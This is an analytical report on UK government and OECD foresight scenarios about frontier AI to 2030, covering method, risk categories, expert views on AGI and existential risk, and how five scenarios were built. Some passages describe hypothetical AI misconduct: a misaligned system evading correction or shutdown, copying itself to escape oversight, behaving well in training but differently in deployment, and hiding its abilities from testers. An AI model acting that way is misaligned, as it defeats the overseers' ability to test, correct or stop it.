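# Government scenario work on frontier AI since 2023

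## What do government foresight units do, and why did they turn to frontier AI in 2023?

Since 2023, governments have been publishing scenarios of how the most capable artificial intelligence systems might develop, mostly up to 2030. A scenario is a coherent story of one possible future. Officials write several at once and test plans against them, without presenting any as a prediction. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote a set of five in 2023 and rewrote it in 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its own paper in February 2026, and other governments have done related work.

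Government scenario work usually comes from a foresight unit, a team of officials who study several possible futures in a structured way to improve decisions made now, and who try to get colleagues elsewhere in government to do the same. The British unit, part of the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), runs training, a monthly introductory session for public servants, several networks and a service that scans for emerging technologies, according to GO-Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*. It also writes reports. GO-Science uses the name "Foresight" for a long series of projects, each of which gathers evidence on a large question that cuts across ministries and explores how things might develop. Past projects covered obesity, flooding and infectious diseases, and the list in GO-Science's *Research at GO-Science* includes one called "Cognitive systems". Officials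 therefore already had a format to use when they took up AI in 2023.

Besides GO-Science, the UK government has a foresight team in the Cabinet Office and futures or horizon-scanning teams in many departments (horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities). Canada has Policy Horizons Canada, and Singapore has its Centre for Strategic Futures. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) points British officials to the work of both, and mentions 35 commercial suppliers from whom public bodies can buy foresight work if they lack the skills or time.

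### Where GO-Science sits

The Government Office for Science advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet on science. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Dame Angela McLean, leads it. It is operationally independent and works across all departments, though according to its *About us* page it belongs to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade for administrative purposes.

That last arrangement is new. While GO-Science was writing its AI scenarios, it worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also ran AI policy. On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) places AI strategy in the Cabinet Office itself, along with the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.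 The people who write the scenarios and the people who make AI policy therefore now answer to different departments. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that the Commons committee that used to oversee DSIT would formally oversee only GO-Science.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) does not make policy. *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), its first paper on the subject, opens with the line "Not a statement of government policy." This lets the office describe futures that no minister would want to endorse, but it also means that no department has to act on them.

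### The Futures Toolkit

The unit's working manual is the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024). GO-Science wrote it with SAMI Consulting for officials who may never have done foresight. Its twelve tools fall into three groups: finding out what is changing, working out what the changes could mean, and deciding what to do. Seven "pathways" combine the tools for particular jobs.

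One of those jobs is to test a policy against scenarios, and it shows best how the method runs:

1. Participants list the drivers of change in their field, meaning the trends likely to shape it, under headings such as political, economic and technological.
2. They place each driver on a grid according to how important it is and how certain its course is. Drivers that are both very important and very uncertain count as critical uncertainties.
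3. For each critical uncertainty they describe two opposite extremes. The scale between the extremes is an axis of uncertainty.
4. They choose two axes that are independent of each other and cross them, which yields four different worlds. The 2025 guide has a small example: one axis runs from open nations to closed ones, the other from a UK that leads in innovation to a UK that follows.
5. They describe what life is like in each world, give each one a name and write it up.
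6. They put the policy into each world in turn and ask whether it would still do its job. This last step is stress-testing.

GO-Science estimates that the whole sequence takes several weeks, with ten to twenty people. A shorter pathway uses ready-made scenarios and fits into a single day, so a team that cannot spare several weeks can take a published set and start at the last step. GO-Science also builds scenarios jointly with departments, as the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* describes, so published reports are only part of what the unit produces.

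The manual describes the expected benefit of a futures project as new ideas, or bad ideas that somebody dropped, and acknowledges that proving the connection afterwards "will be hard". The manual attributes this benefit mostly to decision-makers taking part in the exercise, and much less to giving them a finished report. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a published set of AI scenarios changed anything, because the report is the part they can see.

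### Scenarios, forecasts and four kinds of future

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or of how likely it is, and can be checked against what happens. Suppose a transport ministry is considering a motorway that would open in 2040. A forecaster extends the traffic counts of past decades, tries a few rates of economic growth and reports that traffic will rise by 10 to 30 per cent. A foresight team might describe a country where driverless taxis have replaced most private cars, and another where most people work within walking distance of home, and then ask whether the motorway would be worth its cost in each. A traffic count in 2040 could test the forecast but not the foresight team's scenarios, because the team never claimed that either would come true.

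GO-Science objects that forecasting models depend on the world continuing to work as it does today. An analyst can vary the growth rate to get a high, a medium and a low result, but all three share this assumption, which fails over longer periods. The objection is fair for trend models but less fair for forecasting as a whole, because people on prediction platforms routinely assign probabilities to breaks with the past, including the arrival of human-level AI.

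GO-Science tells officials that no single scenario will come true, but that parts of different ones probably will. Anyone who later compares a set of scenarios with events will therefore nearly always find some matches, so a few matches are weak evidence that the set was good. A better test is whether something important happened that none of the scenarios allowed for.

Futurists also sort futures by the kind of judgement that people make about them. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, traces the usual four classes to an article that Henchey published in 1978:

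- **Possible** futures might happen, perhaps only with knowledge that nobody has yet. Voros's example is warp drive.
- **Plausible** futures could happen, given what people now understand about physical laws and about how societies work.
- **Probable** futures are likely to happen, usually because current trends lead there.
- **Preferable** (or preferred) futures are those that somebody thinks ought to happen.

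All probable futures are plausible, and all plausible futures are possible. A preferred future can fall into any of these groups, since people can want something likely or something outlandish. Futurists often draw the categories as a cone that starts at the present and widens with time. GO-Science's Toolkit includes a version called the "cone of plausibility", in which the line through the middle is the continuation of current trends.

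Voros insists that all these labels are subjective and depend on when someone applies them. The Apollo 11 Moon landing moved through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it became history. This matters for AI because the understanding that makes a future "plausible" can change within months. GO-Science calls its AI scenarios plausible, which on Voros's definition means that each of them could happen, but not how likely any of them is. Some people defend leaving out likelihoods and others do not. A separate tool, backcasting, deals with preferred futures. A group chooses the future it wants and works back to the steps that would lead there.

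### What the UK government meant by frontier AI

The scenarios deal with "frontier AI", a term the government defined for its November 2023 AI safety summit. DSIT's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies it to highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's ...". GO-Science adopted this as "the government's chosen definition".

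The definition of frontier AI has two conditions, and the first is generality. DSIT's *Frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper for the summit, gives as examples the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. It leaves out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3. These were powerful, but each was good at one kind of task. DSIT did allow the summit to consider a few narrow systems with dangerous uses.

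The other condition is a comparison with "today", so the threshold rises as models improve. In October 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, met it. By the end of 2026 a model of that strength falls far short, so anyone reading an older paper has to remember which models existed when it was written. GO-Science dealt with this in its scenarios by defining frontier AI as the most capable and general models available in 2030. It was less careful in one passage of the October 2023 paper, where it wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning and autonomy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". This makes little sense if the best models of the day meet the definition automatically.

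The definition also leaves out danger. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy organisations, had defined frontier AI as foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities might be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The law firm Bristows quotes that definition in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* and thinks that much of the summit's focus came from the paper. The government kept the term but dropped the requirement that a model might be dangerous. This was convenient for scenario writers, because a model counts as frontier AI based on what it can do, and they can vary how dangerous it is from one scenario to the next.

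### Why 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It reportedly had a million users within five days and a hundred million within two months, according to the full scenario report from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). GO-Science emphasised that people could use a very capable model in plain language, without writing code. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, the first of OpenAI's GPT models to accept images as well as text. That month, a large group of AI researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Debate over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction, led to calls for governments to treat the danger as a global priority.

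In June the government announced that Britain would hold the first global summit on AI safety. Business News Wales' *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduced the announcement, which refers to a warning that dozens of leading experts had given the week before. The summit was to consider the risks of AI "including frontier systems", according to Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). The government defined "frontier" later, in the summit introduction that DSIT published on 25 September.

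GO-Science did its desk research and spoke with experts between April and September 2023. The work therefore began about two months before the summit was announced, which suggests that the summit didn't prompt it, though the summit did set the deadline. GO-Science thanked more than fifty experts for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines", and later admitted that it may have missed some evidence and points of view because it worked so quickly.

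Scenarios also suited the problem as officials saw it. Civil servants did not know what was coming next, although the companies that built the models might have had a rough idea. They also did not know who would control the systems, how people would use them or how far governments would cooperate, and each of these could alter the effect of the others. GO-Science considered numerical forecasting "a limited tool" for this problem because it often overestimates or underestimates technological progress.

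The AI scenarios still had an unusually short horizon. In its Toolkit, GO-Science advises setting scenarios at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. Its project on how British society might change on the way to net zero emissions looked to 2050. In 2023 it set its AI scenarios in 2030, seven years ahead. It kept that year when it rewrote them in 2026, so the new scenarios looked only four years ahead, less than the minimum it advises.

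### The main documents

- **25 October 2023:** GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI*, which appeared as an annex to the discussion paper that DSIT wrote for the summit.
- **January 2024, published 28 April 2025:** GO-Science's full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, a further annex to the same discussion paper.
- **February 2026:** the OECD's paper on how AI might develop up to 2030.
- **15 June 2026:** the rewritten UK set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

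## What did the UK's October 2023 paper say about future risks?

GO-Science released its first paper on frontier AI a week before the November 2023 summit, alongside two others. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, DSIT's paper covered what models could do and how they might improve, while a report on generative AI drew on intelligence assessments and looked no further than 2025. The GO-Science paper covered uncertainties and risks up to 2030.

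Many of the studies that GO-Science cites in *Future risks of frontier AI* are preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. The paper also draws on expert advice. Its acknowledgements name seven people from Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, but only one each from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also name Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had begun to warn publicly about the technology, as well as philosophers, engineers, and officials from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Some of these people gave advice and others only reviewed drafts. GO-Science doesn't attribute opinions to any of them, so when it writes that "many experts" believe something, readers can't find out how many or which ones.

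GO-Science admitted that the paper leaned towards technical questions and needed more behavioural and social science. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing whom GO-Science had consulted, praised how the reports summarised the literature. But she wanted more academics involved, including social scientists, so that big technology companies did not end up making the decisions.

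### Capability and context

At its launch, GPT-4 had scored in the bottom fifth on a mathematics competition for American school pupils. AutoGPT, a program that let a language model pursue a goal through many steps, often got stuck in a loop. GO-Science thought it "almost certain" that models would improve, but unclear which abilities would come when. Some of its experts believed existing designs would be enough, given more computing power and data. Others expected this approach to run into limits and developers to need new ideas.

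GO-Science's main argument is that a model's danger depends on both what it can do and the context in which people use it. That context includes who has access to the model, what other systems it connects to, how easily people can misuse it and how well governments cooperate. A few powerful models under tight control in a cooperative world would create different risks from many weaker, freely available models in a divided one. New capabilities cause new kinds of harm only if the measures for managing them also fail. Each of the paper's five scenarios therefore combines a level of capability with a different context.

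GO-Science did not organise the paper around artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as human-level or better performance on most cognitive tasks. It concluded that a focus on AGI "may not be productive" and asked which capabilities would matter instead. A future model might be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Few people would call it AGI, but it could still be dangerous. Experts also define AGI differently, so they would probably disagree about whether a particular system had reached it.

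That argument is convincing for fraud or cyber-attacks, where a model may need only one well-developed skill, but less convincing for loss of control. A system that could resist human correction would probably have to plan, understand its own situation and act in the world, so the breadth of its abilities would matter. GO-Science also did not entirely drop the concept of AGI, as one of its scenarios depends on a company that claims to have built one.

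### When experts expected AGI

The experts gave GO-Science dates from 2025 to 2070 for the first AGI, and some did not think it was possible. Several people at frontier companies considered some form of AGI possible within five to ten years, or by 2028 to 2033. Respondents to surveys from 2011 to 2022 had given human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by dates between 2040 and 2068, while some prediction platforms had much earlier forecasts for AGI.

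GO-Science noted that its range did not come from a representative sample and mainly showed how uncertain experts were. Readers cannot tell where most of the answers fell, and because the range includes "never", no event could prove it wrong. DSIT gave planners slightly more information in its companion paper. It cited some surveys of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw more than a 10 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. DSIT added that critics had questioned these surveys, and that many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect such systems within twenty years.

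GO-Science also warned readers about the early dates predicted for AGI, because many of the experts who said it was imminent had a commercial interest in it. If people believe a company's model is powerful, the company can more easily attract investors and users, and the users' data help it improve the model. GO-Science thought these incentives were "highly likely" to influence what people in the industry said, both publicly and privately.

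The people with a commercial stake also knew the most, since independent experts generally could not examine how the models worked inside. Officials therefore had to choose between well-informed sources and independent ones. A commercial motive is a good reason to discount a claim, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away.

### Eight categories of risk

GO-Science expected the risks of 2023 to persist and grow, including disinformation, cyber-attacks, fraud and biased decisions. It sorted future risks into eight categories:

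1. AI gives new capabilities to a malicious person or group.
2. Someone with no bad intentions uses AI for the wrong purpose.
3. A model performs poorly at its intended job, for example by making biased decisions.
4. AI systems interact with each other and produce results that nobody intended.
5. AI interacts with society, politics and the economy in ways that cause harm.
6. Humans lose control and oversight of an autonomous model, which then takes harmful actions.
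7. People rely on AI so heavily that they cannot undo their dependence.
8. Public concern about AI prevents people from getting its benefits.

GO-Science did not rank these categories or give them probabilities. The categories also differ a lot in breadth, and the fifth could include anything from unemployment to a financial crisis. The eighth is unusual because it treats people's worries about AI as a risk in their own right.

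Experts surveyed since then have not agreed on an order either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts chose, from 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyber-attacks, got only 26.8 per cent, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent. GO-Science had discussed the dominance of a few companies but had not given concentrated power its own category.

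### Three routes to catastrophe

By existential risk, GO-Science meant a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. For a model to create one, it would need control over something with very large effects, such as weapons or financial systems, and countermeasures would have to fail. The harm could also be indirect, for example if an AI system's actions led to a war. GO-Science described three broad routes:

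- **Misalignment:** A highly autonomous system that can improve itself pursues its goals in a way that harms people. It must also be able to avoid correction or being switched off.
- **Single point of failure:** Intense competition gives one company a technical lead. Its model ends up controlling several essential systems, or other models that control those systems are built on it. The systems then fail in unexpected ways.
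- **Overreliance:** People give AI more and more control over essential systems that they don't fully understand, until they can no longer do without it. When something goes wrong, they cannot contain the failure.

Only misalignment requires an AI system that works against its operators. GO-Science obscured this in its executive summary by writing that an existential threat would need systems to "be able to avoid being switched off". In the overreliance route, people might have a working off switch but be afraid to use it, so the summary gives too narrow an idea of how a catastrophe could happen.

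*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), one of GO-Science's sources for the routes, goes further, arguing that existing AI could make other existential risks worse through its social and political effects, without anyone building an unaligned AGI. Experts in the 2026 study seem to have been less worried about dependence, as they ranked "overreliance & unsafe use" only twentieth by severity. But that category also includes everyday misuse, so the ranking is weak evidence of their views on a whole society becoming dependent on AI.

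GO-Science's experts named five capabilities that could make an existential threat more likely:

- agency and autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out many steps towards a goal without human oversight
- the ability to evade shutdown or human oversight, including by copying itself or moving its code to another computer
- the ability to cooperate with other highly capable AI systems
- situational awareness, which might let a model behave well in training and differently once people are using it
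- self-improvement

Four of these five abilities, all except evading shutdown, also appear in the paper's earlier discussion of how frontier AI might progress. GO-Science wrote that more general systems would need greater autonomy and some ability to improve themselves, and that future models might also recognise when someone was testing them and cooperate with other AIs. Its experts said that researchers were already working on all four. Developers could therefore produce most of these dangerous abilities by trying to make their products more useful.

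Experts disagreed about whether such capabilities could appear without anyone designing them. This matters for regulation because it is harder for a government to forbid a capability that emerges unexpectedly during training than one that companies build deliberately. In 2023 there were no agreed tests for the five capabilities, and experts also disagreed about whether reliable shutdown systems were feasible.

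### The passage on existential risk

In the paper's most quoted passage, GO-Science wrote that, because AI is so hard to predict, there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts considered the risk to have "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". The executive summary adds misuse to the conditions for such a threat and gives the experts' view as "highly unlikely".

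The first statement commits GO-Science to very little, because it describes the state of the evidence and would hold whether the true probability of an existential threat was one in a million or one in two. GO-Science could have written just as accurately that there was insufficient evidence to show that AI *would* pose such a threat. In practice, though, the wording it chose puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the risk.

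The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests a rough comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He regards that rate as an upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the whole species, so a risk described only as "highly unlikely" could still be far too high.

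An obvious objection is that the same reasoning could block almost anything, since someone can always imagine a terrible enough outcome. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that some of the field's leading scientists share the concern. This answer is reasonable, but it requires at least a rough probability, which GO-Science's first statement does not provide.

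The second statement reports other people's opinion that the risk is "highly unlikely", so it does not commit GO-Science to any view. City AM's *No10: We can't rule out AI posing 'existential threat' to humanity* wrongly attributed that judgement to experts inside GO-Science. "Many" also doesn't mean "most". In its companion paper, DSIT wrote that many experts thought loss of control was very unlikely, and that many feared it was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. GO-Science mentioned the calls for governments to treat the danger as a priority, but it used "many experts" only for the sceptics.

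It is also unclear what probability GO-Science meant by "highly unlikely". At the end of the paper, it printed the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use to match words with percentages. There, "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 per cent, and the lowest level, "remote chance", means 0 to 5 per cent. If GO-Science meant the phrase this way, the sceptical experts saw at least a one in ten chance of extinction or collapse, which hardly fits "very low likelihood". More likely, it used the phrase loosely, but it did not explain which statements followed the yardstick, and elsewhere in the paper it used other terms from the scale, such as "highly likely" and "almost certain".

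The two statements are compatible, since people often take precautions against things they consider very unlikely. Together they justify studying the risk further, but they do not help a minister decide how much to spend on it or which restrictions would be worthwhile.

### Does this discussion distract from present harms?

GO-Science reported that some experts objected to the whole debate, concerned that nobody could independently test hypothetical capabilities and that attention would move away from "more immediate and certain risks". Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that the emotive claims about extinction and chemical weapons in the Prime Minister's accompanying speech only distracted people from existing risks. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had feared the same distraction but was relieved that the papers focused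 more on near-term risks than he had expected.

GO-Science said that future risks will include more severe versions of today's. It argued that governments and companies can learn what works against current harms, which would be good preparation for "some future Frontier risks". GO-Science also partly agreed with the critics, writing that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient.

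Work on present risks can help with future risks that grow out of them. For example, better defences against AI-assisted fraud should remain useful as fraudsters get better models. DSIT described discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem, because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. But it is harder to see how work on fraud or biased hiring would help with a model that hides its abilities from testers. GO-Science claimed only that work on present risks would help with some future ones, and it did not identify which others would need separate work.

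Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, have since tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as an existential threat, headlines about its immediate harms or benefits, or no headlines. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This effect was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the next experiment did not reproduce it.

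These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation. But survey participants can worry about both at once, whereas a government department has to divide limited staff and money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutional priorities, funding and regulatory attention.

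## How were the five scenarios of 2023 built?

Each scenario in the October 2023 paper paired a level of capability with a different context. GO-Science explains in *AI 2030 Scenarios* that officials identified the main uncertainties, described two extreme outcomes for each, narrowed down the possible combinations and wrote stories for the five that were left. They ran expert workshops, as the Futures Toolkit recommends, and added morphological analysis, a way of listing every combination of outcomes and removing those whose parts do not fit together. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government attended workshops or reviewed drafts. Twenty public bodies contributed, including the Treasury, GCHQ and the Food Standards Agency.

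### Five uncertainties and their extremes

Officials started by looking for factors that were both important and hard to foresee. They counted 27, although the table in the report lists at least 28. The factors include how autonomous models will become, whether developers will run short of computing power, how the public will feel about AI and how much conflict there will be in the world. Officials grouped them into five critical uncertainties and gave each an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030:

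| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement; systems answer requests under human oversight | A first AGI that sets its own goals, improves itself and can act in the physical world |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Big companies control the models; chips and data are scarce | Start-ups and open-source developers run models locally, with less computing power |
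| Safety | Safety work lags behind, and some critical systems depend on AI anyway | Safety work keeps pace, and people can interpret how models reach their answers |
| Level and distribution of use | Few attractive products, little openness about AI, negative public feeling | AI is part of daily life, companies disclose it and the public approves |
| Geopolitical context | Countries withhold resources and regulate in different directions; more conflict | Countries share resources and align regulations; less conflict |

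GO-Science assumed in every scenario that frontier models would keep improving, that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, that AI would make existing harms such as disinformation worse, and that more services would use machine learning. These developments seemed too certain to need an axis. Even the low end of the capability axis therefore means slow progress, while the high end stops at a first AGI. GO-Science put superintelligence, a system that outperforms all humans at every task, among ten "wildcards", which it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. Officials can add a wildcard to a scenario to test whether a plan would still work.

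Each extreme combines several claims that don't always go together. "Higher use", for instance, means that people use AI a lot, companies are open about it and the public is happy. A country where everyone uses AI at work and resents it fits neither end of the axis. GO-Science called the extremes "an unrealistically binary simplification" and used them only to reduce the scenarios to a manageable number, before adding the detail back in.

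### Morphological analysis

Scenario exercises usually cross two axes to produce four scenarios, and GO-Science's *Scenarios* provides a worksheet for this. If officials had done that here, they might have chosen capability and safety, and not deliberately varied who controls the models. Five axes avoid this problem, but with two values each they yield 32 combinations, far more than anyone could write up or use in a workshop.

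Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, worked on this kind of problem from the 1940s until his death in 1974. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) describes how he listed the dimensions of a problem, gave each a range of possible values, and arranged them in a "morphological box" in which every cell held one complete combination. He applied this method to types of astronomical objects, jet and rocket engines, and the law of space travel. The basic idea is older, and *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) credits Leibniz with its first systematic use.

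Tom Ritchey worked at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which developed software for the method in 1995. One early use was to study the future of Sweden's bomb shelters after the Cold War. Analysts described shelter policy along ten dimensions, which gave more than 500,000 combinations, too many to check one by one. But a policy that gives everyone the same quality of shelter cannot also build shelters only in the largest cities, so analysts could discard every combination with both features.

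This works because analysts compare pairs of outcomes instead of whole combinations. Each new dimension multiplies the number of combinations, while the number of pairs grows much more slowly. According to Ritchey, a problem with 100,000 combinations needs only a few hundred judgements about pairs.

Analysts may exclude a pair of outcomes because the two contradict each other logically, as with the shelters, because experience suggests they will not occur together, or because the analysts find the pair unacceptable. Ritchey allows the last kind of exclusion but wants analysts to label it clearly, and he tells them to settle what is possible before they discuss what is desirable.

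### From 32 combinations to 13

*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives the number of pairs among N dimensions as ½N(N − 1), so five axes make ten pairs. Each axis has two extremes, so each pair of axes has four pairs of outcomes, and the experts had 40 judgements to make.

GO-Science's experts thought global cooperation would be difficult if nobody controlled access, but suppose, for illustration, that they had ruled out open access alongside higher cooperation. This would fix two of the five axes and leave three free, removing 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations. Suppose they had also ruled out higher use of less safe systems. That pair appears in eight combinations too, but two of those would already be gone, so the total removed would be 14.

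GO-Science removed 19 combinations and kept 13. If officials did this purely by excluding pairs, they must have excluded at least four, because no choice of three leaves exactly 13. Four can be enough, as in this invented example:

- lower capability with higher use
- higher use with less safe systems
- less safe systems with higher global cooperation
- higher global cooperation with open access

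A handful of judgements can therefore remove more than half of the possible worlds, so it matters a lot which ones the experts made. GO-Science's methodology chapter, in both the web version and the PDF, does not show the 40 judgements, the rejected pairs or the 13 combinations that survived. GO-Science also mentions "impact mapping", but its glossary defines this as a way to decide which features to build into a product, which does little to explain how the scenarios were made.

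What GO-Science did publish is a list, for each extreme, of the outcomes that experts found "most strongly coherent" with it. They thought higher capability went best with three outcomes:

- controlled access, because big companies have the computing power
- less safe systems, because safety work tends to lag behind
- lower cooperation, because powerful AI could start an arms race

These lists show which outcomes fit together well, but a pair that is missing from them may still have passed the test.

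This is thin documentation by Ritchey's standards. He tells analysts to write down the reason for every non-obvious judgement immediately, because they will soon forget it. In his own trials, different groups judged the same set of dimensions and then discussed where they disagreed. Another group could repeat GO-Science's 40 judgements, since the axes are public, but it could not compare its answers with GO-Science's.

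Without the matrix, outsiders also can't check for a mistake that Ritchey considers common among beginners, which is to exclude a pair of outcomes that conflict only through some third factor. The judgements about that factor already cover the conflict, and excluding the pair as well may remove worlds that are possible. GO-Science's experts linked cooperation to higher AI use because they thought cooperation would help prevent large-scale misuse and build public trust. That connection seems to run mostly through safety, so it would be a poor reason to rule out a cooperative world where people use little AI.

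The survival of 41 per cent of combinations is not suspicious in itself. Ritchey finds that between 1 and 10 per cent usually survive, but he adds that scenarios about the distant future often keep more, because so little can be ruled out with confidence. GO-Science's outcomes were also very broad, which makes it less likely that any two contradict each other.

Lack of time is a bigger worry. GO-Science admitted that it may have missed some evidence in its haste before the summit. It also expected parts of the scenarios to date quickly and warned that, as published, they might not suit every question about AI policy. Ritchey advises against rushing the comparison of pairs, because this is when participants from different fields discover that they mean different things by the same word. "Safety" is likely to be one such word, since GO-Science's experts described several schools of thought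 about it, from technical testing to bias and clinical use.

### The vote and the scores

Experts then voted on the 13 combinations, and the result helped GO-Science choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The methodology chapter does not give the number of voters or the result. GO-Science described the exercise again in 2026, for a new set of scenarios that used the same method with six uncertainties, and changed "interesting" to "informative". Likelihood was not a criterion in either version, so a combination could lose the vote even if most experts thought it the most likely of the 13.

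After the vote, GO-Science replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means that models are open.

| Scenario | Global cooperation | Safety | Access | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
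| AI Disappoints | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Several of the five scenarios go against what the experts found most coherent. The experts associated high capability with controlled access, but Unpredictable Advanced AI has the highest scores for both capability and openness. They expected open-source developers to catch up if progress slowed, but in AI Disappoints progress is slow and big companies keep control. They linked low cooperation to poor safety, but AI Disrupts the Workforce combines the safest systems with the least cooperation. Including these less coherent combinations is defensible in a set meant for testing plans, since officials have probably already thought about the ones that everyone expects.

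The scores are rough. Four of the 25 are 3s, halfway between the extremes, so readers cannot trace three of the scenarios to a single original combination. The safety scores are also hard to compare. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge and AI Disappoints both get a 4, even though the former may contain a system too general for anyone to evaluate across all its uses.

### Why none of the scenarios is favourable

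GO-Science followed three principles in writing the scenarios. They had to be plausible, with outcomes that fitted together and a believable path to them by 2030. They had to be stretching, so that officials would confront uncomfortable and unexpected futures. And they had to be "policy-off", meaning that the UK government makes no new intervention in any of them.

The policy-off rule leaves British government action out of the scenarios so that officials can add a policy and think through what changes. If a minister wants to know whether a licensing scheme for AI developers would help, for example, they need a scenario without the scheme. Companies and other governments can still act. GO-Science concedes that it is "implausible to imagine" the British government doing nothing until 2030, so strictly speaking the rule conflicts with the demand for plausibility. The scenarios make more sense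 as baselines than as complete accounts of what could happen.

Most of the experts believed that governments would have to act to control the risks of AI and secure its benefits. GO-Science concluded that a scenario with a good outcome and no new policy would not be credible and would give officials little to work on, so it left out futures that were "largely benign or favourable". It separately described a positive future with higher productivity, more personal public services and faster science, and recommended it as a starting point for backcasting.

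This reasoning is consistent, but when every test world has serious problems, restrictions on AI will tend to look useful, and the benefits they would prevent are easier to overlook. AI Disappoints partly corrects for this, because strict controls would look excessive in a world of weak and fairly safe systems. But none of the five scenarios is a world where AI is very capable and most things go well, which is where a badly designed restriction would do the most damage. The current edition of the Futures Toolkit, which GO-Science published after this exercise, warns against views of the future that are too utopian or too dystopian, because most futures will have both appealing and disturbing features. The five scenarios do include benefits, such as scientific breakthroughs, but always alongside a serious problem.

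The decision to leave out positive futures may also have affected how people outside government reacted. A research company, Thinks, took 32 members of the public through the scenarios in two workshops each. Facilitators reminded participants that the omission was deliberate, but participants still found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. GO-Science thought the design had probably influenced this. It can't be the whole explanation, because participants were already more concerned than excited about AI before they saw any scenario.

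### Can the scenarios support the case for cooperation?

Global cooperation never scores above 3 in the table, while every other column has at least one 5, as well as a 1 or a 2. GO-Science still names stronger international collaboration as one of three "low regret" areas, where action should look worthwhile in every scenario. The other two are reducing bias and improving AI skills. GO-Science argues that problems in these worlds are harder to manage when safeguards are not global.

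Cooperative worlds probably did not fail the consistency test. The experts thought higher cooperation went well with controlled access, safer systems and higher use, and in the invented example above, three of the 13 surviving combinations are cooperative. GO-Science does not explain when these worlds dropped out. They may have lost the vote, or GO-Science may have considered them too favourable. The policy-off rule also makes them awkward to write, because countries at the cooperative end of the axis align their regulations, and Britain could hardly take part without making some new ones. In its advice on testing plans against shocks, GO-Science lists worldwide support for industry safety standards as something "we don't expect".

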